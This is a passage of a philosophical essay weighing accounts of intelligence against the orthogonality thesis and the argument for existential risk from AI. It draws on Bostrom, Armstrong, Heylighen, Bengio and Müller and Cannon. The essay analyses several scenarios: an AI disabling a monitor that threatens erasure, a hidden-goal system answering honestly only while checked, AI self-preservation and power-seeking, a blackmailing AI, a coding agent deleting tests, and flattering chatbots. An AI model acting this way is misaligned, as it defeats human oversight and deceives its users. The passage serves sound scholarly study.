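Aristotle appeared earlier as a source of the instrumental account because he wrote that we deliberate about means. In the same work, the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he also describes cleverness, the ability to hit whatever target one has, which looks much like instrumental intelligence. He says that cleverness is admirable if the target is noble and villainous if it is not. Practical wisdom, or *phronesis*, requires both cleverness and good character, since a person of bad character will mistake the wrong things for worthwhile ends. A brilliant swindler is clever but mistaken about how to live, which Aristotle counts as a failure of practical thinking.

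Immanuel Kant held that reason by itself can rule out some ways of acting, whatever a person wants, because one should act only on principles that one could will everyone to follow. One of his examples is a man who needs money and borrows it on a promise to repay that he knows he won't keep. If everyone in need did this, nobody would believe such promises and the trick would stop working. The man relies on other people following a rule while he makes an exception for himself, and Kant thought any rational being could see what is wrong with that. Hume thought reason had no such power, and wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger.

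People do seem to reason about ends. A man who has spent twenty years getting rich may conclude that money was not worth wanting, and his reasons may persuade his friends. The instrumentalist can reply that he always had some deeper end, such as a good life, and has discovered that money was a poor means to it. This is plausible in many cases. But it suggests that people can correct a goal only by appealing to their other goals, so an agent whose sole final goal is making paperclips would have nothing to appeal to. Kant would say that even this agent could appeal to its own faculty of reason.

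If Kant is right, the orthogonality thesis is harder to defend, because an agent that reasoned well enough would discover that certain goals are indefensible, though the discovery might not change how it acts. But neither Kant nor Aristotle thought that ability guarantees good ends. Near the start of the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant says that intelligence, wit and judgment can become extremely harmful when the will that uses them isn't good, and that coolness makes a scoundrel far more dangerous. Aristotle's clever villain is much the same. Both philosophers would call such a person less than fully rational or wise, but neither doubted that such people exist.

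### Intelligence and wisdom

In *Architectural Wisdom*, Edward Chang (2026), a computer scientist at Stanford, makes a distinction for machines similar to the one Aristotle made for people. He reserves "intelligence" for the ability to optimise a given goal and uses "wisdom" for asking whether to pursue the goal at all. By wisdom he means a layer of controls above the part of the system that does the optimising, not virtue or consciousness. Before the system acts, this layer must make explicit how far ahead it considers consequences, whose interests it counts and which losses would be irreversible. It refers hard cases to people with the authority to decide them.

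Chang argues that wisdom is not just more intelligence, because making an agent better at pursuing a fixed goal doesn't give it any authority to question that goal. He is answering the possible objection that a smart enough agent would consider distant consequences and other people anyway. A paperclip maximiser would consider how people will react to it, but only in order to make more paperclips. He adds that chatbots have kept flattering their users through several generations of more capable models. He also argues that if intelligence implied wisdom, the orthogonality thesis would be false, and that it isn't false. This last argument assumes the thesis, so it can't help anyone find out whether the thesis is true.

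Chang's opening examples don't quite fit his distinction either. In one, a patient takes pain relievers for a bad back while the underlying injury gets worse. In another, someone tells a coding agent to clean up a project's files, and it deletes the tests that would have revealed faults in the code. But the patient presumably wanted to be healthy, and the person giving the instruction wanted software that works. The patient and the coding agent chose bad means to those goals. An agent with more instrumental intelligence could have done better without questioning the goals.

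The story of Gilgamesh is closer to the example Chang needs. Gilgamesh seeks immortality after the death of his friend Enkidu, fails to find it and returns to his city, whose wall is still standing. In Chang's reading, he gives up the goal of preserving himself and adopts the goal of preserving what lets a community endure. But he changes his goal after finding that he can't achieve it, which is a weaker criticism of the goal than finding that it was never worth achieving.

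The proposal still offers useful vocabulary. People who care about good ends can call what they think is missing "wisdom", and instrumentalists can go on using "intelligence" as before. But it doesn't establish whether intelligence and wisdom tend to occur together in practice. Chang thinks they don't, and concludes that engineers will have to build in wisdom separately.

### A profile of abilities

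Early in the twentieth century the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others. He inferred a general factor, *g*, behind their performance. Later researchers on mental testing placed a layer of broad abilities beneath it, including reasoning about new problems, acquired knowledge and short-term memory. The best-known theory of this kind is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. On this view, a profile of scores describes a person's intelligence better than a single score does.

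Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) apply the theory to machines in *A Definition of AGI*. They define artificial general intelligence as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their overall score gives equal weight to ten abilities, including mathematics, working memory, visual processing and speed. When the paper appeared, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored less than 60 percent overall and close to zero on storing new long-term memories.

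The profile is most useful for exposing gaps like this. A well-read office worker who forgot each day's events overnight would be very bad at most jobs, and an average over ten tests would understate the problem. Humans are also our only clear example of general intelligence, so it makes sense to start from the abilities psychologists have found in them.

Legg and Hutter's answer to the 52 experts applies here too, since they count abilities only as means of achieving goals. A machine with a poor memory might still achieve its goals by keeping good notes. Spearman's correlations are also facts about people and needn't hold for machines, as with Deep Blue, which could play chess but had no other abilities.

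None of the ten abilities concerns the choice of goals. Chang makes the same point about most working definitions of AGI, which describe what a system can do but not which goals it pursues. A paperclip maximiser could in principle score 100 percent, though perhaps not if the list included the ability to reflect on one's own goals, as the notion of general intelligence used by Müller and Cannon does.

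### Intelligence in the service of living

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that intelligence and values can't easily be separated, because they evolved together. He starts from the fact that a living thing has to keep rebuilding itself. A cell takes in food, makes its own parts from it and expels the waste, and if this process stops, the cell dies. Biologists call this *autopoiesis*, or self-production. Because the cell depends on it, some things are good for the cell and others are bad, which isn't true of a rock or a river.

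Animals that detect poison before it kills them leave more descendants. Natural selection therefore produced internal substitutes for itself, which Heylighen, following the psychologist Donald Campbell, calls *vicarious selectors*. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry that could kill it. Perception and reasoning developed for the same purpose, so vision picks out dangers and opportunities and largely ignores the neutral background. Heylighen concludes that intelligence in evolved creatures is loaded with values from the start.

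He then extends the argument to machines by way of the *frame problem*, the impossibility of examining every sequence of events that might be relevant to a decision. In chess, with about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, there are

$$30^{60} \approx 4 \times 10^{88}$$

possible sequences, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. The real world offers far more. An agent therefore needs a sense of what is relevant, and Heylighen thinks that values provide it. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, acquire theirs from human writing. If someone asks one to design a system that maximises paperclip production, he argues, it will never suggest using human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible continuation. He believes that the orthogonality thesis therefore doesn't apply to these models, and that an agent with one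 overriding goal would drown in possibilities.

His own example counts against the more general conclusion. Stockfish also ignores nearly all of the $10^{88}$ sequences, partly with the help of a neural network trained to identify promising positions. That network is a relevance filter tuned entirely to winning at chess. A paperclip maximiser would need a filter tuned to making paperclips. Such a filter would be much harder to build for the open world than for a board game, and learning from human text may be the easiest way to get a good one. This is a reason to expect something like human values in systems trained on human text, but it isn't a reason to reject the orthogonality thesis, which says that a capable system could have other values.

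Heylighen also argues that a machine could never eliminate every obstacle to its plans, since the obstacles range from hurricanes and rust to termites and nesting birds. That seems true, but people run factories without listing every possible obstacle.

In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, Yudkowsky and Soares draw nearly the opposite lesson about values and beliefs from Aesop's fable of the fox and the grapes. The fox can't reach the grapes and decides that they were probably sour. If he later turns down a chance to get them easily, he loses something he wanted because he let his failure affect his beliefs. They argue that a mind works better when it keeps its predictions separate from its preferences. Heylighen could partly accept this. An animal's desires may properly determine whether it looks at the grapes, even though they shouldn't determine how sweet it expects them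 to be.

A stricter version of the evolutionary view sets out what caring about anything requires. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo says that to care about survival, a machine would need a body whose parts depend on one another and on the outside world, with no guarantee that they will keep working. Di Paolo belongs to the *enactive* school, which holds that thinking grows out of an organism's efforts to maintain itself. He imagines a robot that loses its skills if it doesn't use them but can overheat when it does. Such a robot might ask to put off a task until tomorrow.

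In the same article, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton appeals to instrumental convergence, and expects any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals to make survival one of them. Di Paolo's robot would put its own existence before other people's tasks. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Di Paolo describes what it would take for a machine to care about surviving, while Hinton describes a reason to stay switched on that a machine could act on even if it cared about nothing.

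Yudkowsky and Soares give a similar reply to the evolutionary argument as a whole. They think evolution kept producing animals that act as though they want things because pursuing an outcome flexibly overcomes more obstacles than following a fixed routine. In *Will AIs have human-like emotions?* they expect AI systems to act this way too, because it helps with winning. On this explanation, animals developed the ability to pursue outcomes flexibly because they needed to survive, but the ability can serve other ends.

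Heylighen's description of present AI fits the orthogonality thesis in one respect. He calls these systems *allotelic*, meaning that their goals come from someone else. A system that pursues whatever goal its user gives it is close to an intelligence that can serve any goal, apart from the limits it has absorbed from human writing.

### Understanding without goals

Everyone discussed so far has assumed that a highly intelligent system would pursue goals, whether its own or its user's. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues question this in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They propose a *Scientist AI*, which would explain the world and answer questions about it without acting in it. One part would generate theories to explain observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions, with a probability for each answer. If asked whether a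 new drug damages the liver, it might reply that there is a 12 percent chance, without aiming to sell the drug or protect the patient. They also suggest using it as a guardrail for other AI systems, by having it estimate how likely a proposed action is to cause harm.

Yudkowsky and Soares divide intelligence into prediction and steering, but they argue that good prediction requires steering. This is their reply to the idea of building a machine that only predicts, which their division makes attractive. To work out a new piece of physics, a system may have to design an experiment, build the apparatus, notice halfway through that it needs stronger magnets and change its plan. Even deciding what to think about next is a kind of steering.

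Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review of their book, answers that this shows only that systems without agency can't make certain predictions. A weather model that can't run experiments will be less accurate than one that can, but the better model still can't control the weather. This is a fair answer to the point about experiments, though some of the knowledge people most want from a Scientist AI may depend on them. People could run those experiments themselves, but more slowly.

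The review's answer doesn't cover the steering of thought, which any system that reasons would have to do. A reply to the forum post on *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* offers a better test for that. A system that is good at answering "Which action would maximize the expected amount of X?" may not want X. To find out, we can also ask it which action would maximize Y. If it answers both questions equally well, it is probably using planning as a method, much as a calculator uses long division. If both answers keep leading towards some third thing, it has a goal that nobody asked for. The test is hard to carry out because a system with a hidden goal might have reason to answer honestly while people are checking.

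Even a system that passed could be used to pursue goals. Someone could ask it which series of actions would produce the most paperclips and then carry out those actions. Together, the person and the system would be pursuing paperclips very capably, and whoever asks the questions would choose the goal.

A Scientist AI would pose a difficulty for the instrumental account if intelligence means success at an agent's own goals. A system with no goals can't succeed at them, so it would have no intelligence, even if it could explain the causes of every known disease. The account avoids this result if a tester sets the goals. A Scientist AI would not refute the orthogonality thesis, which doesn't say that every intelligent system must have a final goal. More importantly, if a Scientist AI is possible, an argument that begins with a highly capable AI needs a further reason to conclude that the AI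 will pursue any goal.

| Family | What it adds to achieving goals | Could a highly capable system have arbitrary goals? |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding (Searle, Haugeland, Smith) | Grasp of meaning, or caring about the truth | Yes, unless capability itself depends on understanding |
| Practical reason (Aristotle, Kant) | Judging ends as well as means | Yes for Aristotle's merely clever agent; a fully rational one would reject some goals |
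| Profile of abilities (psychometrics, Hendrycks and colleagues) | Separate scores for separate abilities | Yes, unless the abilities include reflection on goals |
| Service of living (Heylighen, Di Paolo) | Values that come from self-maintenance, or from human text | Unlikely in evolved creatures or systems trained on human text; not shown to be impossible |
| Understanding first (Bengio and colleagues) | Explanation of the world, with goals optional | It might have no goals of its own, though its users could supply any |

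## Does the instrumental account make it true that goals can be arbitrary?

The orthogonality thesis doesn't follow from the instrumental account, even though that account puts no condition on an agent's goals. Suppose we define strength as the ability to lift heavy weights, without mentioning height. This definition doesn't imply that people of every height could lift 200 kilograms, because that depends on bones and muscles. Similarly, a definition of intelligence that leaves out goals doesn't guarantee that highly capable agents could have arbitrary goals. It only rules out dismissing the paperclip maximiser on the ground that nothing with such a silly goal deserves to be called "intelligent".

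In decision theory, the thesis does follow almost immediately, because an agent's utility function is independent of its probabilities. Heylighen complains that the theory assumes this separation. Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends the thesis at length but partly agrees. He says it is trivially true of an AI whose programmers write in its utility function, since they could write in a different one. But neural networks and human beings have no separate utility function to swap, so whether such systems can combine great ability with any goal is an empirical question.

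In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky also intends the thesis as an empirical claim. As he understands it, the thesis would be false if agents had special trouble working out how to keep pursuing paperclips, or how to design successors that would pursue them, but had no such trouble with being nice to all sapient life.

### Possible, buildable or likely?

People use the name "orthogonality thesis" for at least three claims. The *possibility claim* is that for more or less any final goal, a highly intelligent agent with that goal could exist. The *buildability claim* is that if people can build highly intelligent AI at all, they could build it with more or less any final goal. The *likelihood claim* is that the AI people actually build has a substantial chance of having goals that are bad for us. The first two claims don't imply the third. For example, any car manufacturer could build a car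 that speeds up when the driver brakes, but it would be a mistake to expect to find one for sale.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people often defend the possibility claim and then draw conclusions that need the likelihood claim. It attributes this partly to the word "orthogonal", which many readers take to mean "uncorrelated". On that reading, knowing how intelligent an AI is would tell us nothing about its goals, which is a stronger claim than any of the three. In a poll by the post's author, 14 of 16 people said the thesis implies no relationship, or only an extremely weak one, between intelligence and goals. In a second poll with different wording, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility. The polls are too small to show how common the confusion is, but they suggest that the name is a poor choice.

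### Bostrom's defence

Bostrom mainly argues that a search for the best means can serve any goal. A planner that can find the cheapest supply of steel can use the steel to make hospital beds or paperclips. He pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where almost every point represents a logically possible agent.

He also tries to weaken the intuition that clever minds must want sensible things. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem about as different as two people can be, yet their brains are nearly identical compared with the whole range of possible minds. All the highly intelligent beings we know are humans, who occupy a small part of that range, so they are a poor guide to what a machine must want. This is a good reason to distrust the intuition, but Yudkowsky, who uses a similar argument, admits that it could apply equally well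 to any property of a mind.

Bostrom then considers an objection. A sufficiently intelligent agent might come to believe that some things are wrong, and the belief itself might move it to act differently. Hume's separation of belief from desire would block this, but philosophers still dispute it, so Bostrom gives three ways in which the orthogonality thesis could be true without it:

- The agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override whatever its beliefs move it to do. A smoker who knows that cigarettes kill may feel some pull to stop, and light another.
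- High intelligence might not bring the motivating beliefs with it.
- Someone might build a system so alien that it has nothing like our beliefs and desires, but still steers effectively towards a given outcome.

Suppose there are objective moral facts, and anyone who fully understands them is moved to act on them. Bostrom finally argues that an agent could still be excellent at choosing means while lacking some other part of rationality that it would need to understand those facts fully. He models this agent on the man Parfit imagined, who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays.

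But whether such a gap is harmless depends on the goal. If the man also wanted as little pain as possible over his whole life, he would do very badly at this, because he would keep putting off agony until Tuesday. Similarly, an agent with no grasp of morality might be excellent at smelting metal but bad at predicting people who act on moral beliefs, which could limit its ability to achieve any goal that involves dealing with people.

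Bostrom's replies all describe ways in which the thesis *could* be true, which suits his purpose because he claims only that nearly any combination of intelligence and goals is logically possible. He shows that neither accepting objective moral facts nor rejecting Hume refutes this claim by itself. Someone who thinks that great ability depends on the faculty he imagines removing will still disagree, and his definition of intelligence doesn't settle that disagreement.

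### Armstrong's three steps

Armstrong, who worked at the same Oxford institute as Bostrom, tries to show more. He concedes that the thesis, "taken literally, is false", because of a few odd exceptions, and then defends a restricted version in three steps. He starts with agents that could exist in theory, moves to human-level AI that people could build, and ends with superintelligent AI.

The first step uses AIXI, the ideal reward-collecting agent, which would pursue any measurable goal extremely well if rewarded for success. No computer can run AIXI, so Armstrong imagines asking an agent with similarly impossible resources to design a machine that could exist in our world and would achieve some goal G. If the agent would succeed, such a machine is possible, even though the agent itself could not exist.

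He argues that anyone who denies this must also say that a human society would fail at the same task, even with a million years and enormous resources. To give the society a motive, he supposes that a truthful and powerful being promises it great goods if it designs the program and destruction if it doesn't, and guarantees that nobody will ever run the program.

AIXI is a doubtful example of an agent with an arbitrary final goal, because its only final goal is reward. Yudkowsky notes that it would be hard to rework a computable version of AIXI so that its goal is to create diamonds in the world, rather than something about its own sensory data. He doesn't think this hurts the thesis, which needs only one suitable design for each goal. But the argument then depends mostly on Armstrong's imaginary designer, who can succeed only if a suitable machine is possible. The thought experiment shows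 that a critic has to deny a lot to reject the thesis, but a critic with a firm enough view about minds could do so.

The second step concerns human-level AI. Armstrong thinks that if we can build it, we can build it with any goal a human has had, for example by copying a particular person's brain. Human goals already vary widely, from those of saints and firefighters to those of serial killers.

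To go beyond human final goals, Armstrong considers things people do only as means. Many people would fill in forms or walk dogs with great care at gunpoint, and the gun wouldn't make them any less intelligent. He suggests combining the gunman and the victim in one program, in which a simple monitor would check progress towards G and threaten to erase the rest of the program if progress stopped.

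This is one of his weaker suggestions, because the victim's final goal is still to survive, and a capable victim would try to disable the gun. Armstrong answers that a humanlike victim would soon adopt the gunman's goals as its own, as some hostages do. His other methods include an "anti-agent" whose only goal is to thwart someone else, even after that person's death. Together, his suggestions make a fair case for the buildability claim at human level, at least for goals that people can understand.

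Armstrong describes two ways the thesis could fail for superintelligent AI. *Convergence* would mean that every superintelligence people design ends up with one of a few goals. *Incompleteness* would mean that large categories of goals are out of reach. He thinks convergence is very unlikely, because designers who suspected it would try to prevent it, and all of them would have to fail. A villain, for example, would use every trick to stop his AI from becoming moral. Armstrong admits that this argument is weaker against incompleteness, which would be enough to refute the thesis.

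His best argument involves an *oracle*, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world. Suppose we connect one to a human-level AI whose goal is G. The human-level AI asks the oracle what would happen if it took each available action, then takes the one that best achieves G. Together, the two make a superintelligent agent with goal G. Anyone who rejects the thesis for superintelligence must therefore hold that nobody could build an oracle. That seems hard to believe, since any superintelligence has to predict the consequences of its own actions, and it would be strange if this skill worked only for certain goals.

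This argument also has a gap, because the human-level AI can ask only about actions it thinks of. That would be enough in chess, where a weak player could become unbeatable by checking all 30 or so legal moves with an oracle. In the wider world, the best plan might be one that only a superintelligence would think of. An oracle that also proposed plans would close the gap. A critic could reply that devising good plans, unlike forecasting, takes judgment about ends, but would then have to explain why.

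Armstrong claims to have made the thesis more likely for agents that people could build, but not to have proved it. For designers, he treats the thesis mainly as a warning that high intelligence won't guarantee good goals.

### Does a strange goal make an agent less able?

The weak form of the thesis is that some possible agent pursues paperclips because it wants them, not because anyone pays it. Yudkowsky's strong form adds that this goal needn't make the agent twisted or inefficient. He imagines aliens who pay us a million dollars for every paperclip we make. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many, and we wouldn't forget to grow food in the meantime. According to the strong form, an agent that wants paperclips could be at least as good at making them as we would be in that case.

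The example shows that planning for paperclips isn't hard for a mind like ours. But the people in it still have all their ordinary human interests, and these may help them notice what is relevant, as Heylighen thinks values do. A critic could accept that the paid humans would plan well and still doubt that a mind with no other values would do as well. Yudkowsky answers that if curiosity about electromagnetism eventually leads to more paperclips, a sufficiently intelligent maximiser will see this and study electromagnetism. That seems right for an agent that is already very capable, but it is less clear that it explains how a learning system with only one interest would become that capable.

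### From possible to likely

Neither Bostrom's nor Armstrong's main arguments support the likelihood claim. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* lists several ways in which high intelligence and acceptable goals might go together in practice. Nearly all developers want AI that is safe for people, and giving it such goals might be no harder than giving it others. The most practical route to AI might be to copy evolved brains, which would give it familiar motives. The author doesn't estimate how likely these possibilities are, and objects only that others dismiss them by citing the orthogonality thesis.

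*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* also grants that agents with strange goals are possible, but argues that among self-improving agents in competition, those whose goals lead them to value intelligence and keeping their options open would tend to win. The post predicts that any goal these agents finally converge on would be "neither human morality nor paperclips", but the pursuit of intelligence itself. If this is correct, it refutes the idea that intelligence and goals are statistically unrelated. It does not refute the claim that arbitrary goals are possible, or give any reason to expect a kind AI.

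The possibility claim can still support caution. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses the thesis only to say that training a very capable system doesn't guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare or an aversion to power. It argues that if agents with most possible final goals would tend to seek power, we shouldn't be *extremely* confident before deployment that our own AI won't. This conclusion is modest, but a developer about to release a superintelligence would need to be extremely confident. Predicting that the AI will probably seek power would require evidence about how people train it.

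### Where the thesis fails

Some of the exceptions are mainly logical curiosities. Besides Bostrom's clever agent that wants to become stupid, Armstrong mentions one that wants to impress people who want it to be less efficient. He excludes such goals because they refer to the agent's own intelligence. He also excludes goals too complicated for the agent to use. An agent couldn't function if it needed five planets' worth of material to write down its goal, or twenty years to check what the goal was.

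Impossible goals can be an exception because of how the instrumental account defines intelligence. Yudkowsky gives the example of making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. An agent could have this goal and reason brilliantly about it, but it would never succeed. The agent therefore has no intelligence if intelligence is success at one's own goals, though it may have plenty if intelligence is a skill that could serve other goals.

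*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a more serious exception, in which an intelligent agent rewrites its own final goal because of how others will treat it. In one example, an AI promises a person called Alice a reward for her help.

Suppose the AI cares only about paperclips, and that it can make 1,000 of them with Alice's help but only 300 without her. It promises her a reward for helping, which would reduce its total by 200. Once Alice has helped, the AI can keep its promise and end up with 800 paperclips, or break it and have all 1,000. Alice expects it to break the promise, as it would, so she refuses to help and the AI gets 300.

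Now suppose the AI first rewrites its utility function, in a way that Alice can verify, so that breaking a promise counts as badly as losing 500 paperclips. After Alice helps, keeping the promise is worth 800 to it and breaking it is worth 1,000 − 500 = 500. Alice therefore knows that the AI will keep the promise, and she helps. The AI ends up with 800 paperclips instead of 300. The change was a good idea by its old goal, so a paperclip maximiser intelligent enough to see this would stop being a pure paperclip maximiser. A less intelligent one would not have thought of the change, so the agent's final goal now depends on its intelligence.

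Miller and colleagues say such a change requires that the AI care how other agents treat it and that those agents can at least partly see its goal. A good reputation might sometimes achieve the same thing without any change, but not when the AI would gain enough by cheating. They argue that in an extremely competitive world of similar AIs, any AI that kept much of its original goal would die, so the survivors might converge on nearly the same goal.

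How much this damages the thesis depends on how we read it. Miller and colleagues distinguish a strong reading, on which more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any final goal in *every* environment, from a weak one, on which each pair is compatible in *some* environment. (Yudkowsky's strong and weak forms concern a different question, whether a strange goal makes an agent less able.) Miller and colleagues accept that the examples refute only the strong reading. They also accept that the thesis applies in full to an AI far more powerful than everything around it, the kind people fear most, because such an AI needn't worry about how anyone treats it. The new goals wouldn't have to be kind ones either, since an AI might also rewrite itself to become a more convincing blackmailer.

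### Two questions of fact

How we define intelligence doesn't determine whether a very capable agent could have arbitrary goals. If everyone agreed with critics of the instrumental account to call an agent intelligent only if it understood what it was doing and had sensible ends, a paperclip maximiser would no longer count as intelligent, but it would be just as powerful. Yudkowsky argues that if an agent can build Dyson spheres, hypothetical structures that surround a star to collect its energy, it makes no practical difference whether we call it intelligent or its ends reasonable. Equally, if no machine could become that capable without coming to care about people, defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals wouldn't make a paperclip maximiser possible.

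Since redefining "intelligence" changes no machine, the dispute turns on two questions:

1. Does great ability to achieve goals require understanding, or reflection on goals?
2. If it does, do understanding and reflection constrain an agent's final goals?

To conclude from a richer account of intelligence that highly capable AI won't have terrible goals, one has to show both that such capability requires understanding and reflection and that these rule out terrible goals. If a machine could outmanoeuvre every government on Earth without understanding anything, it would be no less dangerous even if Searle were right about understanding. If it did need to understand and reflect, it might do both and still have the goal of making paperclips.

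On the first question, Häggström says he would struggle to name any aspect of intelligence that wouldn't serve some goal, so he regards all intelligence as instrumental. He means this as a defence of the argument for AI risk. But if reflection is useful for achieving goals, a highly capable agent is more likely to have it, which makes the second question more pressing. Still, reflection can be useful without being necessary, just as a sense of direction helps a taxi driver but a satellite navigation system works without one.

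On the second question, humans are the only clear examples of beings that reflect on their goals. Armstrong points out that great scientists have ranged from the humane Charles Darwin to the vindictive Isaac Newton, and that a few scientists did real evil, including Shirō Ishii, who led Japan's biological warfare programme, and Ted Kaczynski, a mathematician who posted bombs to strangers. These people could understand what they were doing and think about whether to do it, so these capacities don't guarantee good goals in humans, though they may still influence them. These scientists also belong to the same small cluster of minds as Arendt and Benny Hill, so their cases provide little evidence about machines.

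A constraint on which goals an AI can have might not make it safer. Yudkowsky reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano gives some weight to the idea that only certain goals would stay stable in a powerful AI that reflects on itself, and that human-friendly goals might not be among them.

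## Does the argument for existential risk use "intelligence" in two senses?

Müller and Cannon think that the usual argument for existential risk from AI skips both of these questions, because "intelligence" changes its meaning partway through. They reconstruct the argument like this:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
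3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

In this debate, an existential risk is mainly a risk of human extinction. Müller and Cannon call the argument's first premise the *singularity claim*. The second premise is a shortened form of the orthogonality thesis. Häggström, who defends the argument, accepts that this version captures an important part of many researchers' thinking about the danger.

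Müller and Cannon believe that both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" has a different sense in each. The singularity claim is true of general intelligence, which is the whole range of human cognitive abilities at human level or above. The orthogonality thesis is true of instrumental intelligence, which serves whatever goal the agent already has. But the premises don't support the conclusion if the word that connects them changes meaning. Müller and Cannon conclude that the argument is invalid as it stands, and that using one sense throughout would make at least one premise false.

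### Where the two senses come from

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and would soon far exceed human intelligence. Bostrom also defines superintelligence by comparing a machine with humans in virtually every domain of interest. Müller and Cannon take the singularity claim to be about a mind like ours with more of everything.

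When Bostrom defends the orthogonality thesis, however, he writes about the search for good means to a given end. Müller and Cannon point out that in formal models of this kind of intelligence, someone supplies the reward function, and it stays the same no matter how good the system becomes at collecting reward. AIXI, for instance, cannot revise what counts as reward.

Both senses do appear in the literature, but it is less clear that the singularity claim needs the richer one. Good's reasoning uses only one intellectual activity, the design of machines. A machine that outdid us at engineering, planning and persuasion would be hard to control even if it couldn't appreciate a poem. The claim therefore requires very broad ability, but perhaps not every human ability, and a dangerous machine might lack the ability to reflect on goals.

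A defender of the argument might answer that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, so anything with superhuman general intelligence would also be superb at achieving goals, and the orthogonality thesis would apply to it. Müller and Cannon reply that the thesis would apply only to the instrumental part of its intelligence. Suppose a self-driving taxi has steering that could take it anywhere, but also a system that keeps it off closed roads. The taxi can't reach some destinations. Similarly, a generally intelligent agent might be able to plan for any goal, while some other part of its intelligence prevented it from keeping certain goals.

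Müller and Cannon are right about the logic here, but they still have to prove that reflection on goals works like the system that refuses closed roads. If the taxi's extra equipment were a radio instead, the taxi could go anywhere its steering allowed.

### If intelligence is general

If "intelligence" has the general sense in both premises, the orthogonality thesis implies that an agent far better than humans at virtually everything, including thinking about ethics, could still have any goal. Müller and Cannon find this hard to believe because humans can reflect on their goals. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could ask whether it was worth doing, and stop. An intellect that greatly exceeds ours should be able to do the same.

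Müller and Cannon see four ways to resist this. One could say that intelligent agents cannot reflect on their goals, that they can but wouldn't, that they would reflect but never revise a goal, or that they would revise their goals but not act on the new ones. Müller and Cannon reply that humans do sometimes reflect, revise their goals and act accordingly, so anyone who takes one of these positions needs "very substantial new arguments".

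Häggström rejects two of the four positions. An agent that couldn't reflect on its goals would lack an ability that humans have, so it wouldn't fit the definition of superintelligence. An AI's goal is whatever it acts to achieve, so an AI that "revised" its goal from making paperclips to protecting ecosystems, but went on making paperclips, would not have changed its goal. He defends a mixture of the other two, on which a superintelligent AI would sometimes reflect on its final goals but would rarely have a reason to change them.

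The human evidence is also weaker than Müller and Cannon suggest. It shows that a generally intelligent being *can* give up a goal, but they need to show that it couldn't keep a terrible one. People also reflect for years and keep their goals. Müller and Cannon write that the orthogonality thesis "denies any relation between intelligence and the ability to reflect on goals", but the thesis as Bostrom words it is much weaker. It would be true even if every superintelligence could reflect and most gave up silly goals after doing so, as long as others could exist that kept theirs.

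### If intelligence is only instrumental

Suppose "intelligence" has the instrumental sense in both premises. Müller and Cannon grant that an agent could be superintelligent in this sense, and point out that some already are. DeepMind's programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero play Go far better than any human. Nobody thinks that AlphaZero will cause human extinction. Giving it more time to search would only produce better moves, because its search, like Stockfish's, covers only the game.

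Such a program would be dangerous only if it stepped outside what Müller and Cannon call its *frame*, the set of things it treats as relevant to its problem. They discuss an example from Omohundro, whose work on "basic drives" lies behind the instrumental convergence thesis, in which a computer has the goal of playing chess as well as possible. It realises that more computing power, a reliable electricity supply and its own survival would all help. It might also study its opponents' psychology, and even decide that the safest plan is to kill all humans. According to Müller and Cannon, this computer is dangerous only because it can consider things beyond the board, and that ability is a mark of general intelligence. An adult playing chess with a small child can do this too, and might let the child win so that both enjoy the game.

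They also compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, and his problem of fighting and surviving stays much the same. The general's problem changes as the battle develops. She has to work out what matters now before she can work out what to do, and she may decide to lose a battle to win the war. Müller and Cannon think a definition of intelligence misses this difference if it describes both people simply as solving problems.

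Müller and Cannon then ask where the frame is supposed to stop widening. Russell says that a robot told to fetch coffee would realise that it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. Müller and Cannon ask why a robot that can realise this couldn't also realise that it should reflect on its goal. They call any line between the two realisations arbitrary.

But their own example suggests a line between instrumental and final goals. The general reconsiders everything except whether to win the war. Giving up a battle changes one of her instrumental goals but not her final goal. A general who decided that the war was unjust and went home would better illustrate what they have in mind.

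The two chess players also do different things, because considering more options doesn't by itself change the standard for choosing among them. Suppose the computer calculates a 70 percent chance of winning if it makes its best move and ignores its failing battery. Once it can consider things outside the board, it finds that arranging a new battery first would raise its chance to 80 percent. It may also consider losing on purpose, but that option scores 0 percent because the computer still ranks every option by the chance of winning. The adult who lets the child win is using a different standard, the enjoyment of both players.

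This answers the charge that the line is arbitrary, but a real machine that could operate in the open world might still need abilities that also led it to question its standard. Müller and Cannon mention a "significant concern" of this kind, that great instrumental ability would require understanding other agents and how they reflect on their goals. Their examples don't establish that it would, and a detective can understand exactly how a thief thinks without questioning her own goals.

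### What could AlphaGo+++ think?

To illustrate the supposed line, Müller and Cannon imagine AlphaGo+++, a hugely improved AlphaGo with the goal of winning at Go. They say that the argument for existential risk requires it to be capable of thoughts like these:

- It could win by bribing its human opponent, so it will rob a bank to pay her.
- It can't win if it is switched off.
- The more it dominates the world, the better its chances.
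- It should kill all humans, because that would improve its chances.

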